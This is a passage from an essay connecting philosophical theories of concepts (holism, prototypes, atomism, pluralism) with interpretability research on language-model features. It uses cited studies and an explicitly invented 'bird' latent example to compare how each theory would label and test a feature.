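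The Dallas result shows more than this, because the answer depends on both the state and the relation that the prompt asks about. But a better sign of inference is that the answer depends on what the thinker takes to be true. "There is no salt on the table" may still bring pepper to mind, whereas a person who learns that a premise is false stops relying on it. A researcher could check for this with two short prompts that both mention Ohio, only the first of which places Dallas there.

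| First sentence, before the question about the capital | If the links are associations | If the model infers |
|---|---|---|
| "In this story, Dallas is a city in Ohio." | "Ohio" about as strong as in the other prompt | "Ohio" replaces "Texas"; answer "Columbus" |
| "In this story, Dallas buys its corn from Ohio." | "Ohio" about as strong as in the other prompt | "Texas" stays; answer "Austin" |

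If the features behave as in the last column, the researcher should then swap the strengths of the "Ohio" and "Texas" features between the two prompts and check whether the answers change to match. Without this test, the right answers might be coming from another route.

Without interventions, it is hard even to establish that a link is causal. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, look for links by running many texts through a model and predicting later features from earlier ones. If $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ hold the strengths of the features at an earlier and a later point, they choose the table of weights $A$ that minimizes

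$$\lVert Z_j - A^{\top} Z_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1.$$

The second term pushes most weights to zero, and each remaining weight counts as a link. On a benchmark with known circuits, the method was about as accurate as methods that intervene, and it used much less computation. But its links show only dependence, which need not be causal. Suppose an earlier "cooking" feature, left out of the analysis, drives both "salt" and "pepper". The regression may then draw a link from "salt" to "pepper" even though setting "salt" to zero would have no effect on "pepper". Yin and colleagues say they want a "dependency skeleton", not the causal effect of each link. The method is a sensible way to choose which links to test, since nobody can intervene on every pair among millions of features.

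### Relations that carry over between contexts

Links between concepts can also be distances and directions. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied these with a reverse dictionary task. They gave models some descriptions paired with words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and the model had to supply "moon". The task covered 1,854 kinds of object. Llama 3.1 70B got 75% right after one example and 88% after 24.

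From about the middle of the network onwards, the activations for these concepts shared a subspace, and the concepts kept nearly the same arrangement within it from layer to layer. To test whether the model uses this subspace, Xu and colleagues corrupted part of the prompt and then restored only the part of the activation inside the subspace.

| Intervention, with 24 examples | Result at the most affected layers |
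|---|---|
| Corrupt the descriptions in the examples, then restore the subspace | 91% of the lost performance returns |
| Corrupt the words in the examples, then restore the subspace | 88% returns |
| Corrupt the new description, then restore the subspace | 98% returns |

Removing the subspace cut the probability of the right word by more than half at the worst layers. The model kept some of its ability, so other parts of the activation must carry some of the same information. Keeping the subspace and removing everything else did little harm until the last few layers.

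Their last experiment bears most directly on links. When the model has inferred "moon" and "lamp" under one set of examples, the difference between the two activations is a vector from LAMP to MOON. Xu and colleagues used other concepts to learn a rotation from the subspace for one set of examples to the subspace for another. They applied this rotation to the vector and added the result to the activation for "lamp" under the second set. The answer shifted towards "moon", and with enough examples the shift was nearly as large as with a vector taken from the second set itself. So the relation between two concepts carries over to a new context, and the model's answer depends on it.

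This is evidence that the arrangement of concepts affects what a model does, although the effects were weaker in smaller models and the method finds only linear structure that accounts for much of the variation. It isn't yet evidence for conceptual role semantics, because an arrangement can affect behaviour without giving the concepts their content. Shelving related books together helps a library's readers, but it doesn't determine what is in the books. The arrow from LAMP to MOON also isn't an inference, since nothing about lamps supports a conclusion about the moon.

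### If every link counts

If links do fix content, a theorist must explain which ones. "Squirrel" is linked to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia". "Squirrel" is also linked to everything that squirrels are not, such as buildings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument that leads from here to holism:

1. Some of a word's inferential links are part of its meaning.
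2. If some are, all are.
3. So all of them are.

Atomists reject the first step. Molecularists reject the second and hold that only a few links determine a concept's content. For example, the content of "kill" might depend on its links to "cause" and "die". Holists accept the conclusion.

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore thought the conclusion was disastrous, because it makes meanings unstable. If every belief about dogs helps to fix what "dog" means, then someone who stops believing that dogs make good pets no longer means the same thing by "dog". They wouldn't have changed their mind, because there would be no claim that they used to accept and now reject. Two people who seem to disagree about dogs would be talking about different things. People could communicate only if they already shared all their beliefs, and then they would have nothing to tell each other. Psychology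 would suffer too, because it generalizes about people who share a belief, such as everyone who believes there is water in front of them, and no two people with different beliefs would share one.

Interpretability faces the same difficulty because no two models have exactly the same links. On this view, no two models could both have a BIRD feature, and a little more training on squirrels would change the content of every feature in a model. A researcher could never say that a finding about one model's "bird" feature also holds for another's.

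Molecularism would avoid this, but it needs a principled way to choose the links that fix a feature's content, which Quine's doubts about analytic truth make hard to find. Attribution graphs don't supply one, because researchers prune them by the size of each effect on one prompt. The size of an effect is a poor guide to meaning. For example, a model's strongest link from "robin" might well be to "Batman", which isn't part of what the bird's name means.

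Holism also helps explain how inferential roles combine. Critics object that the roles of "pet" and "fish" don't combine to give that of "pet fish", since people infer that a pet fish weighs less than three ounces, which follows from neither word. The philosopher Ned Block replied that the role of "pet" can include "weighs less than three ounces if it's a fish". The roles then combine, but only because such remote links count as part of a word's role.

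Holists can also reply that their view doesn't commit them to instability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if every link helps determine a word's meaning, some changes to the links may leave the meaning the same. Similarly, every vote in an election helps determine the winner, but changing one vote rarely changes who wins. The comparison shows that stability is possible, but a holist still needs a rule for how links together determine meaning, just as an election needs a rule for counting votes.

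Akeel Bilgrami, another philosopher, proposed that people in a conversation need to share only the beliefs relevant to it. When someone offers you sugar for your coffee, you both need to know that it is sweet, but your other beliefs about sugar can differ. Similarly, one of the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's "Texas" group is active on text about law and government in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues note that its connection with law hardly matters for naming the capital but could matter a great deal in another prompt. On Bilgrami's view, two models could share TEXAS when they name capitals and differ over it when they discuss courts. The weakness of the proposal is that people, and perhaps models, may also differ about what is relevant.

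### Comparing neighbours

Most holists give up identical meanings and settle for similar ones. Fodor and Lepore answered that similarity still requires some identical meanings. Suppose that your CAT resembles mine because we both believe that cats are mammals and make good pets. We can share those beliefs only if we also share MAMMAL and PET, and a holist has to deny that we do. They also argued that a vector space doesn't help, because how similar two words are depends on the space's dimensions, which someone has to choose.

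In *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) defend similarity by comparing relations between words instead of their positions. The dimensions of a learned space usually have no meaning of their own. Rotating the whole space can change every coordinate, but the distances between words stay the same. So they propose comparing a word across two spaces by listing its nearest neighbours in each, which works even if the spaces have different numbers of dimensions.

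They tested this by adding text to a body of writing and checking which words' neighbours changed. First they built word vectors from Gertrude Stein's 522,000-word novel *The Making of Americans* by counting which words appear within ten words of each other. Then they added a Hemingway story of under 1,500 words. In a larger test, they trained a small neural network on 143 million words of Wikipedia, with and without the 21 million words of the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. We can measure stability as the share of a word's listed neighbours that stay on its list after the text is added.

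| Word | Uses in the original text | Uses in the added text | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| know | 1,405 | 3 | 9 of 9 |
| glass | 2 | 5 | 0 of 9 |
| atomism | 9 | 662 | 7 of 10 |

For "know", every similarity changed slightly, but the same words appeared in the same order. "Glass" lost "chandeliers" and "prisms" and gained "saucer" and "waiter", because Hemingway's story takes place in a café where people drink from glasses. "Can" was as stable as "know" in the larger test, keeping all ten of its neighbours. The change in "atomism" is harder to judge, because some of its three losses may be due to chance. The network starts from random weights, so its results would vary a little even if it were trained twice on the same text.

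These results answer part of the instability argument. A change to one word affects all the others, but for well-established words the effect is tiny. Grindrod and colleagues consider the objection that they don't say how similar two meanings must be for communication to succeed. They reply that success may be a matter of degree. If you tell a cook that you like peas and then get marrowfat peas, which you don't like, you notice a difference that was always there between what you and the cook mean by "peas". Researchers who compare features could likewise ask whether two "bird" features are similar enough for a finding about one to hold for the other.

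The reply to Fodor and Lepore works less well for features than for words. Grindrod and colleagues can tell that "understand" is a neighbour of "know" in both spaces because the word has the same spelling in both. Features have no spelling, and matching them by their labels assumes that the labels are right, which takes for granted the shared content that the comparison was supposed to explain. A researcher can instead run the same texts through both models and pair the features that are active on the same passages. This avoids the circularity, but it relies on what activates each feature as well as on its links to other features, which concedes something to the atomist.

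Relations alone may not even be enough to tell features apart. If a model arranged the seven days evenly around a circle, turning the circle by one day would leave every distance between days unchanged, so nothing in the circle would make one point Monday rather than Tuesday. Links to features outside the circle, such as those for weekends and office hours, could determine which point is which day if we can already identify those features.

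### What lies between two features

Grindrod, who prefers holism to the view that word meanings consist of features, wants to add features to this network of neighbours as nodes alongside words. This requires the features to be countable. A feature is a direction, and between any two directions there is always a third. If every direction in between were also a feature, there would be infinitely many features, which would be hard to treat as nodes in a network.

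The nearest-neighbour view requires gaps between features, so that each feature has definite others closest to it. Countability doesn't guarantee such gaps. Fractions are countable, since we can put them all in a numbered list, but between any two fractions there is another, so no fraction has a nearest neighbour.

Grindrod argues that the gaps exist because nothing meaningful lies halfway between the features for salt and air conditioning. We shouldn't expect another feature even between those for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall, which are close together in Claude 3 Sonnet. This argument relies on intuitions about meaning, but the linear representation hypothesis provides a way to check it. If activations are sums of feature directions, the point halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning" is both features at half strength. A text about sea air corroding an air conditioner might produce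 an activation close to that point. So the point is meaningful, but as a combination of the two features rather than a third feature.

The same arithmetic gives a different result for features that are close together. Suppose that "Keller" and "Goodall" share a general direction $p$, perhaps for admired women, and that each adds a direction of its own, $c$ or $g$. If all three directions are orthogonal and have length one, then

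$$\text{Keller} = \frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \text{Goodall} = \frac{p + g}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \text{halfway} = \frac{2p + c + g}{\sqrt{6}}.$$

The cosine similarity with $p$ is 0.71 for each woman's direction but 0.82 for the direction halfway between them. A direction between the two may therefore be close to a broader feature that covers both women. That would be a counterexample to Grindrod's claim about this pair, but it wouldn't fill the space with infinitely many features, so gaps would remain.

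In their experiments, Gupta and colleagues found nothing meaningful between the days of the week, which supports the gaps between meanings in at least one case. Temperatures and ages fit Grindrod's view less well, because 25 degrees lies between 20 and 30. Grindrod allows for such cases by requiring only that the space be partly discrete, and gives "tall" as an example of a meaning that varies continuously.

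A more practical problem is that the number of features depends on the autoencoder. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, eleven latents replaced a smaller dictionary's single San Francisco latent. Those eleven could fill a list of the Golden Gate Bridge latent's ten nearest neighbours and push out the latents for other bridges. The Golden Gate Bridge latent's content would then seem to have changed, although the model was the same. Comparing features by their distances to a fixed set of words would be better, because that set doesn't grow with the dictionary.

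### Roles without reference

Two features with the same role may not be about the same thing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. When a person says "A bat is stuck in the window", their intention determines whether they mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, but the paper argues that nothing determines this when a model produces the sentence.

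Defenders of conceptual role semantics reply that at least some words don't need reference. Perhaps a model means AND by "and" if it is disposed to go from "A" and "B" to "A and B", and back. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare this to an electronic AND-gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The gate has the right structure, but its ones and zeros might stand for bright and dim, or for nothing. If we let 0 stand for "true" and 1 for "false", the same gate outputs "true" whenever at least one input is true, so it computes OR.

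They also imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English, in the same proportions, but with completely different meanings. A model trained on that community's text would have the same weights as one trained on English, and so the same features and links. If the two models' features are about different things, the difference can't come from their links.

This seems to me a strong argument against the idea that links fix reference, but it doesn't show that a model's outputs are meaningless. Some philosophers hold that links fix a word's role in thought while something else fixes what it refers to. For language models, that something else could be the history of the words, a reply that Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss and that comes from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. As with "Gödel", a person whose only belief about the mathematician Peano is false can still refer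 to him, because other people already used the name for him. A model's training text consists of words with such histories.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a speaker borrows a word's reference only by intending to use the word as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. The intention needn't be conscious. On their account, an implicit belief needs only internal units that correspond to things and vary with them systematically, and an implicit intention needs only a connection from such units to behaviour. The features for Dallas and Texas look like reasonable candidates. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have anything of the kind, partly because "bat" gets the same vector whichever meaning it has, but that is true only before attention adds information from the rest of the sentence.

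Fodor and Lepore challenged two-factor theories by asking what keeps role and reference together, and why something couldn't have the role of "water" and refer to the number four. In a trained network, role and reference at least have a common source, because the same passages about water shape a water feature's links and connect it with people's use of the word.

The story about the other community also assumes that the model is trained only on text. If the community's members captioned photographs, they would put the word "bridge" under pictures of something else, and a model trained on both the pictures and the captions would have different weights. Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge latent is active on photographs of the bridge as well as on its name, so its connections are not limited to other words.

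## One feature read by each theory, and how to choose

This case and its numbers are invented. A researcher finds a latent whose strongest examples are all about birds. The researcher writes six short passages that end with the same sentence, "It was still on the wall at noon", and records the latent's strength at the word "It". In one passage, vets have replaced a robin's feathers with fur and given it leathery wings. It can still fly, but everyone takes it for a bat. The last four columns show roughly what each theory predicts.

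| Passage about | Strength | Definition | Prototype based on looks | Theory of animal kinds | Tag for birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a robin | 4.5 | active | strong | strong | active |
| a sparrow | 4.5 | active | strong | strong | active |
| a penguin | 3.5 | active | medium | strong | active |
| a robin altered to look like a bat | 3.0 | active | weak | strong | active |
| a statue of a robin | 1.5 | silent | strong | weak | silent, or active by mistake |
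| a bat | 1.0 | silent | weak | weak | silent, or active by mistake |

### What each theorist would do next

A classical theorist needs a definition for the label. "Descended from the last common ancestor of living birds" fits all six passages if the latent counts as active above 2. "Animal with feathers" also fits all six if the threshold is 3.2, because the altered robin then counts as inactive. An ordinary bird, such as a kiwi, that activated the latent less than the statue does would count against both definitions, since no threshold could then separate birds from everything else. To look for a threshold inside the model, the researcher could next use a vague passage ("Something was on the wall"), raise the latent from 1 to 4.5 in small steps, and ask the model at each step whether the thing is a bird. A sudden change in the answer near 2 would favour ancestry, and one near 3.2 would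 favour feathers. If the answer changes gradually, the definition may be a convenient summary for the researcher, but the model probably doesn't use it.

The table rules out a prototype based only on looks, because the altered robin activates the latent twice as strongly as the statue. But prototypes can also include habits. Suppose the label is "has many of the properties of a typical bird", and that a beak and feathers count for 1.5, flying for 1 and laying eggs for 2. The robin and sparrow then score 4.5, the penguin 3.5, the altered robin 3, the statue 1.5 and the bat 1, which matches the table exactly. The researcher chose these weights after seeing the results, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems, and the next step is to predict new cases. A siskin should score 4.5 and a cassowary 3.5, however often people write about them. If the siskin activated the latent much less than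 the penguin did, frequency would be a better explanation than typicality.

A theory theorist might label the latent "has the nature of a bird", where that nature normally comes from bird parents and explains the feathers and eggs. This reading predicts that the altered robin will activate the latent more than the statue or the bat, and it does. The table doesn't include a bat altered to look like a robin. If that bat activated the latent more than the altered robin, looks would matter more than origin, which would count against this reading. The researcher should also ask the model what the altered robin's young will look like, since a theory of animal kinds ought to affect the answer.

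An atomist would label the latent "bird". The latent activates more strongly for some real birds than for others, but this fits the label because the differences could come from whatever mechanism connects the latent to birds. The atomist still has to explain the responses to the bat and the statue. If bats still activated the latent after the researcher had blocked its response to birds, "bird" would be the wrong label. To check the statue, the researcher could set the latent to zero in passages about bird statues and measure the model's prediction loss. A text about a stone robin may mention its beak and wings, so the latent could be useful there. If it is, the response to the statue is probably not a mistake, and "birds and likenesses of birds" would be a better label.

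### Eggs or parents?

The prototype reading and the theory reading can fit the table equally well. In the prototype's scoring rule, the researcher can replace "lays eggs" with "has bird parents" and keep the weight of 2. Every score stays the same, because the robin, sparrow, penguin and altered robin have both properties and the statue and bat have neither. More generally, let $b$, $v$, $e$ and $p$ be 1 if the thing has a beak and feathers, flies, belongs to a kind that lays eggs, or has bird parents, and 0 otherwise. The strength is then

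$$f = 1.5\,b + v + w_e\,e + w_p\,p, \qquad w_e + w_p = 2.$$

The six passages determine the sum of the last two weights but not the individual weights. The altered bat wouldn't help, since it also has neither property and both readings give it 2.5.

A new passage about a grass snake might help. Grass snakes lay eggs, so the egg reading predicts a strength of 2 and the parentage reading predicts 0. But if the latent did not activate, a prototype theorist could answer that the relevant property is laying hard-shelled eggs in a nest. Intervening inside the model would be more decisive. If the researcher has found separate features for egg-laying and bird parentage in earlier layers, they can run the model on the passage about the altered robin with one of these features set to zero and the other held at its usual value.

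| Intervention | Strength if eggs matter | Strength if parentage matters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Set "lays eggs" to zero, hold "bird parents" | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Set "bird parents" to zero, hold "lays eggs" | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Holding the other feature fixed matters because the model may infer egg-laying from parentage, and removing parentage would then also remove egg-laying. If each intervention lowered the strength to 2, both properties would count equally.

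Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, describes the same problem in image networks. A unit may respond to the part of a picture that shows an aeroplane, but that part also shows a tube with wings, so the pictures alone can't determine which description is right. Räz also cites the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's warning that the best hypothesis in a limited set may be false, because the true one may not be in the set. Here, the latent might mainly raise the probability of words such as "beak", "nest" and "wing", much as the "John" neuron promoted a name, and none of the four readings would lead us to check that. Räz recommends using several independent methods and trusting a label more when they agree, though their agreement is only as reliable as the methods themselves.

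### Parts and links of the same feature

The statue activates the latent without being an animal, but whether this shows that ANIMAL isn't part of BIRD in this model depends on the reading. With a threshold of 2, BIRD hasn't occurred, so the statue isn't a counterexample. An atomist who calls the activation a mistake has to accept that BIRD did occur, because mistaking a statue for a bird involves thinking of a bird. But the model might also have mistaken the statue for an animal, in which case ANIMAL could still be part of BIRD.

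The passage about the robin provides a cleaner test. As with COLOUR and RED, the researcher subtracts the "animal" direction at the word "It", with a random direction as a control, and asks the model whether the thing on the wall breathes and whether it has a beak. If only the answer about breathing gets worse, ANIMAL is not part of BIRD.

The links test needs a prompt in which eggs matter, such as the robin passage followed by "What might turn up in its nest?" Suppose an "eggs" feature in a later layer has a strength of 2.1 on that prompt, and falls to 0.4 when the researcher sets the bird latent to zero. Without the question, its strength is about 0.1 whether or not the latent is set to zero. The model then has a disposition to go from birds to eggs, and the question triggers this disposition. We can use this to predict what the latent will do, but we still don't know whether the link is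 part of what the latent means.

### One concept with several structures, or several concepts

Human concepts also give some support to more than one theory. Laurence and Margolis list eight things that theories of concepts are meant to explain, including quick categorization, careful categorization, combination and stability, and conclude that no theory explains them all. They propose that a concept has an atomic core linked to a prototype, a theory and perhaps other structures. For the concept of a bird, the core refers to birds, combines with other concepts, and stays the same when beliefs about birds change. People use the prototype for quick judgments and the theory for careful ones. The view that concepts have several types of structure is called pluralism.

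Its main difficulty is deciding which linked information belongs to the concept. People believe that birds fly and that birds are smarter than rocks, but only the first belief seems a plausible part of BIRD. Laurence and Margolis suggest counting a structure as part of the concept if it is robust and theoretically significant, for example because nearly everyone has it, but they admit that this is only a sketch.

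Daniel Weiskopf defends a different pluralism in *Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content*. On this view a person has a family of bird-concepts rather than a single one, perhaps including a prototype and a causal theory, and the task determines which of them the person uses. People usually judge birds by their resemblance to familiar ones, yet participants in an experiment by Lance Rips could accept an animal as a bird if its parents were birds, even though it looked, ate and reproduced like an insect. Weiskopf also separates what a concept refers to from how it represents it. Someone who takes a ferret for a cat misidentifies the animal, while someone who recognizes a tailless cat as a cat, but thinks of cats as having tails, is wrong only about what the cat is like.

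The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the main objection, that something has to make all of these concepts *bird*-concepts. The obvious answer, that they all refer to birds, may fail because a prototype seems to leave out very unusual birds that a theory would include. Weiskopf can reply that something other than the prototype itself may determine what it refers to, though he grants that philosophers haven't settled what that is.

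The two views suggest different results when a researcher damages a network. Suppose a model judges some animals by looks and others by parentage. If both kinds of judgment rely on a shared component, as Laurence and Margolis's view suggests, removing that component should disrupt both. If the model has two separate bird-concepts, it should be possible to disrupt either kind of judgment without affecting the other. The researcher would have to check that the shared component doesn't just read the word "robin", since removing such a component would disrupt both kinds of judgment on either view.

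### Machery's case for dropping "concept"

Edouard Machery, in *Précis of Doing without Concepts* (2010), accepts much of Weiskopf's picture but draws the more radical conclusion that psychologists should drop the word "concept" and name the specific kinds of information it covers. In psychology, Machery says, a concept of dogs is the information about dogs that people retrieve by default when they categorize, reason and so on. This information comes in at least three kinds: prototypes, theories and exemplars (memories of particular dogs). They differ in content, take part in different processes and probably develop differently. Scientists want categories whose members share many discoverable properties, as samples of water do, and Machery argues that concepts have too little in common to form one. He adds that the word encourages psychologists to look for a general theory that doesn't exist.

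The argument holds only if these are separate concepts, not parts of one. Machery offers two signs of this: retrieving one piece of information doesn't make the other easier to retrieve, or the two lead to conflicting judgments and the person treats neither as overriding the other. For example, between 20% and 80% of participants, depending on the sentences, agreed both that tomatoes are in a sense a fruit and that they are in a sense not. Machery regards this evidence as tentative.

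Both signs have counterparts in a network. A researcher could strengthen a feature that tracks parentage and check whether a feature that tracks appearance becomes more active. They could also ask the model about the altered robin in many different wordings. If the model's answer is "bird" whenever the question concerns what the animal really is, parentage overrides appearance, and the two features are probably working as parts of one concept. If the answer changes with the wording, Machery's second sign is present.

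The main objection comes from Weiskopf (2010), in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*. Vision may use prototypes too, but visual prototypes can't combine freely with other representations, and nobody could form one for something imperceptible, such as inflation. Weiskopf argues that psychologists need the word "concept" to distinguish prototypes that have these limits from those that don't. Concepts are therefore a functional kind, united by their shared role. Margolis and Laurence (2010), in *Concepts and Theoretical Unification*, add that Machery has to explain how such different things can all refer to dogs. The review *Doing without concepts by Edouard Machery* (2010) criticizes Machery for multiplying concepts instead of eliminating them.

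David Danks, in a commentary published with Machery's précis, denies that the three kinds differ so deeply. He showed that models of all three are special cases of graphical models, which represent relations as a diagram of connected points with numbers attached. But two representations can share a mathematical form and still differ in other ways. For example, all the latents in an autoencoder share one formula, but one may track spelling and another parentage.

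Interpretability researchers could follow Machery most of the time and drop the word "concept" without losing much. "Follows parentage more than looks" is a more useful description of a latent than "represents the concept BIRD", because it helps researchers decide what to test next. But Weiskopf's point is a reason to keep the word for features that a model can combine freely with others. Gonnerman and Weinberg (2010) also argue in *Two uneliminated uses for "concepts"* that the term can guide research even if there are no important generalizations about concepts.

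### Why the network doesn't divide the same way

Laurence and Margolis's picture fits a network less well than it seems to. The latent would be the atomic core, the features near it the prototype, and the circuit it belongs to the theory, but each of these matches fails.

A concept's core should be stable and combine with other concepts. Splitting and absorption make latents unstable, and adding an adjective to a noun turns off many of the noun's latents. A direction in the model's own activations is a better candidate for the core, since it can still be present when the latent is inactive. But its reference would depend on what connects it to birds, which nobody can determine from the direction alone.

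Treating a feature's neighbours as its prototype confuses two kinds of similarity. A prototype of BIRD contains properties, such as having feathers and flying. The nearest neighbours of a "bird" latent are more likely to be latents for kinds of bird, such as eagles, or things associated with birds, such as nests, rather than properties that birds share. Similarly, the Golden Gate Bridge latent is surrounded by latents for other places in San Francisco. The weights of a prototype, if there is one, are more likely to be in the connections that activate the latent, which in the invented case run from features for feathers, flight and eggs.

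Circuits aren't theories either, although a theory may need them. The circuit that closes a string of code with the right quotation mark follows a rule without explaining anything, and a link from salt to pepper can be part of a circuit without being an inference. An attribution graph also covers only one prompt. A theory of animal kinds should apply to many prompts and might involve a different circuit for each, so a single graph can't show that the model has such a theory.

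### Choosing a reading for a job

A researcher may have to use a feature before knowing which theory is true of it. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, distinguishes using a concept to describe data from using it to infer something new. The two aims often conflict, because a model that follows its data too closely predicts new cases badly. "Birds and, more weakly, statues of birds and bats" describes the table better than "bird" does, but it doesn't help us predict how the latent will respond to a moth. Otsuka therefore advises stating the criterion before judging a model. The same advice applies to labels. A researcher's purpose can make one reading more useful than another, but it can't make that reading true, since the altered robin will activate the latent at 3.0 regardless of the purpose.

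For *detecting a topic*, a definition is the best place to start, even if the model doesn't have one. Someone building a filter for texts about birds has to decide what counts, including whether statues do, and can then measure errors against that decision. If statues don't count, a threshold of 2 sorts all six passages correctly. A researcher thinking of typical birds might set it at 4 and miss the penguin and the altered robin, which would halve recall. An atomist might dismiss the response to the statue as a mistake, but the statue passage would still set off the filter at a threshold of 1.2. The definition needn't hold everywhere. Weiskopf describes a child whose concept of a fork covers only the forks at home, which is enough at mealtimes.

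*Changing behaviour* requires knowing where activations normally lie, so reading the feature as a prototype or region is more helpful. The bird passages produced strengths between 3 and 4.5, so settings in that range are sensible for getting the model to write about birds. A definition would count everything above the threshold as equally a bird, and 45 would seem as good as 4.5. With its Golden Gate Bridge feature set that far above the normal range, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. Someone who wants to remove a topic and treats the latent as a tag may set it to zero and assume that birds are gone, when a separate "robin" latent still adds the bird direction. Measuring that direction in the activation itself would reveal the problem.

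When the aim is *explaining an answer*, a researcher needs the theory reading or the links test. Suppose the model says that the altered robin's chicks will grow feathers. On the prototype reading, we might say that the animal resembles a bird, but that is a poor explanation when everyone takes it for a bat. A better explanation would show that "bird parents" activated the bird latent, that the latent promoted "feathers", and that suppressing the parentage feature changes the answer. The theory reading can mislead because a chain of sensible labels sounds like reasoning even when the links are mere associations. The researcher should therefore also change the premise, for example to say that the parents were really bats, and check whether the answer changes.

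*Comparing two models* is easiest on the atomist reading, since the researcher can pair latents that respond to the same passages even if their links differ. A holist might wrongly refuse to apply any finding about one model to the other. But latents with the same reference can still behave differently. Suppose a latent in the second model has the same strengths as the first for the robin, sparrow and penguin, but 1.2 for the altered robin and 3.0 for the statue. Both latents could be labelled "bird", and their lists of strongest examples could be identical. But the second responds more to appearance than to parentage, so a finding about how the first model treats disguised animals wouldn't apply to it.
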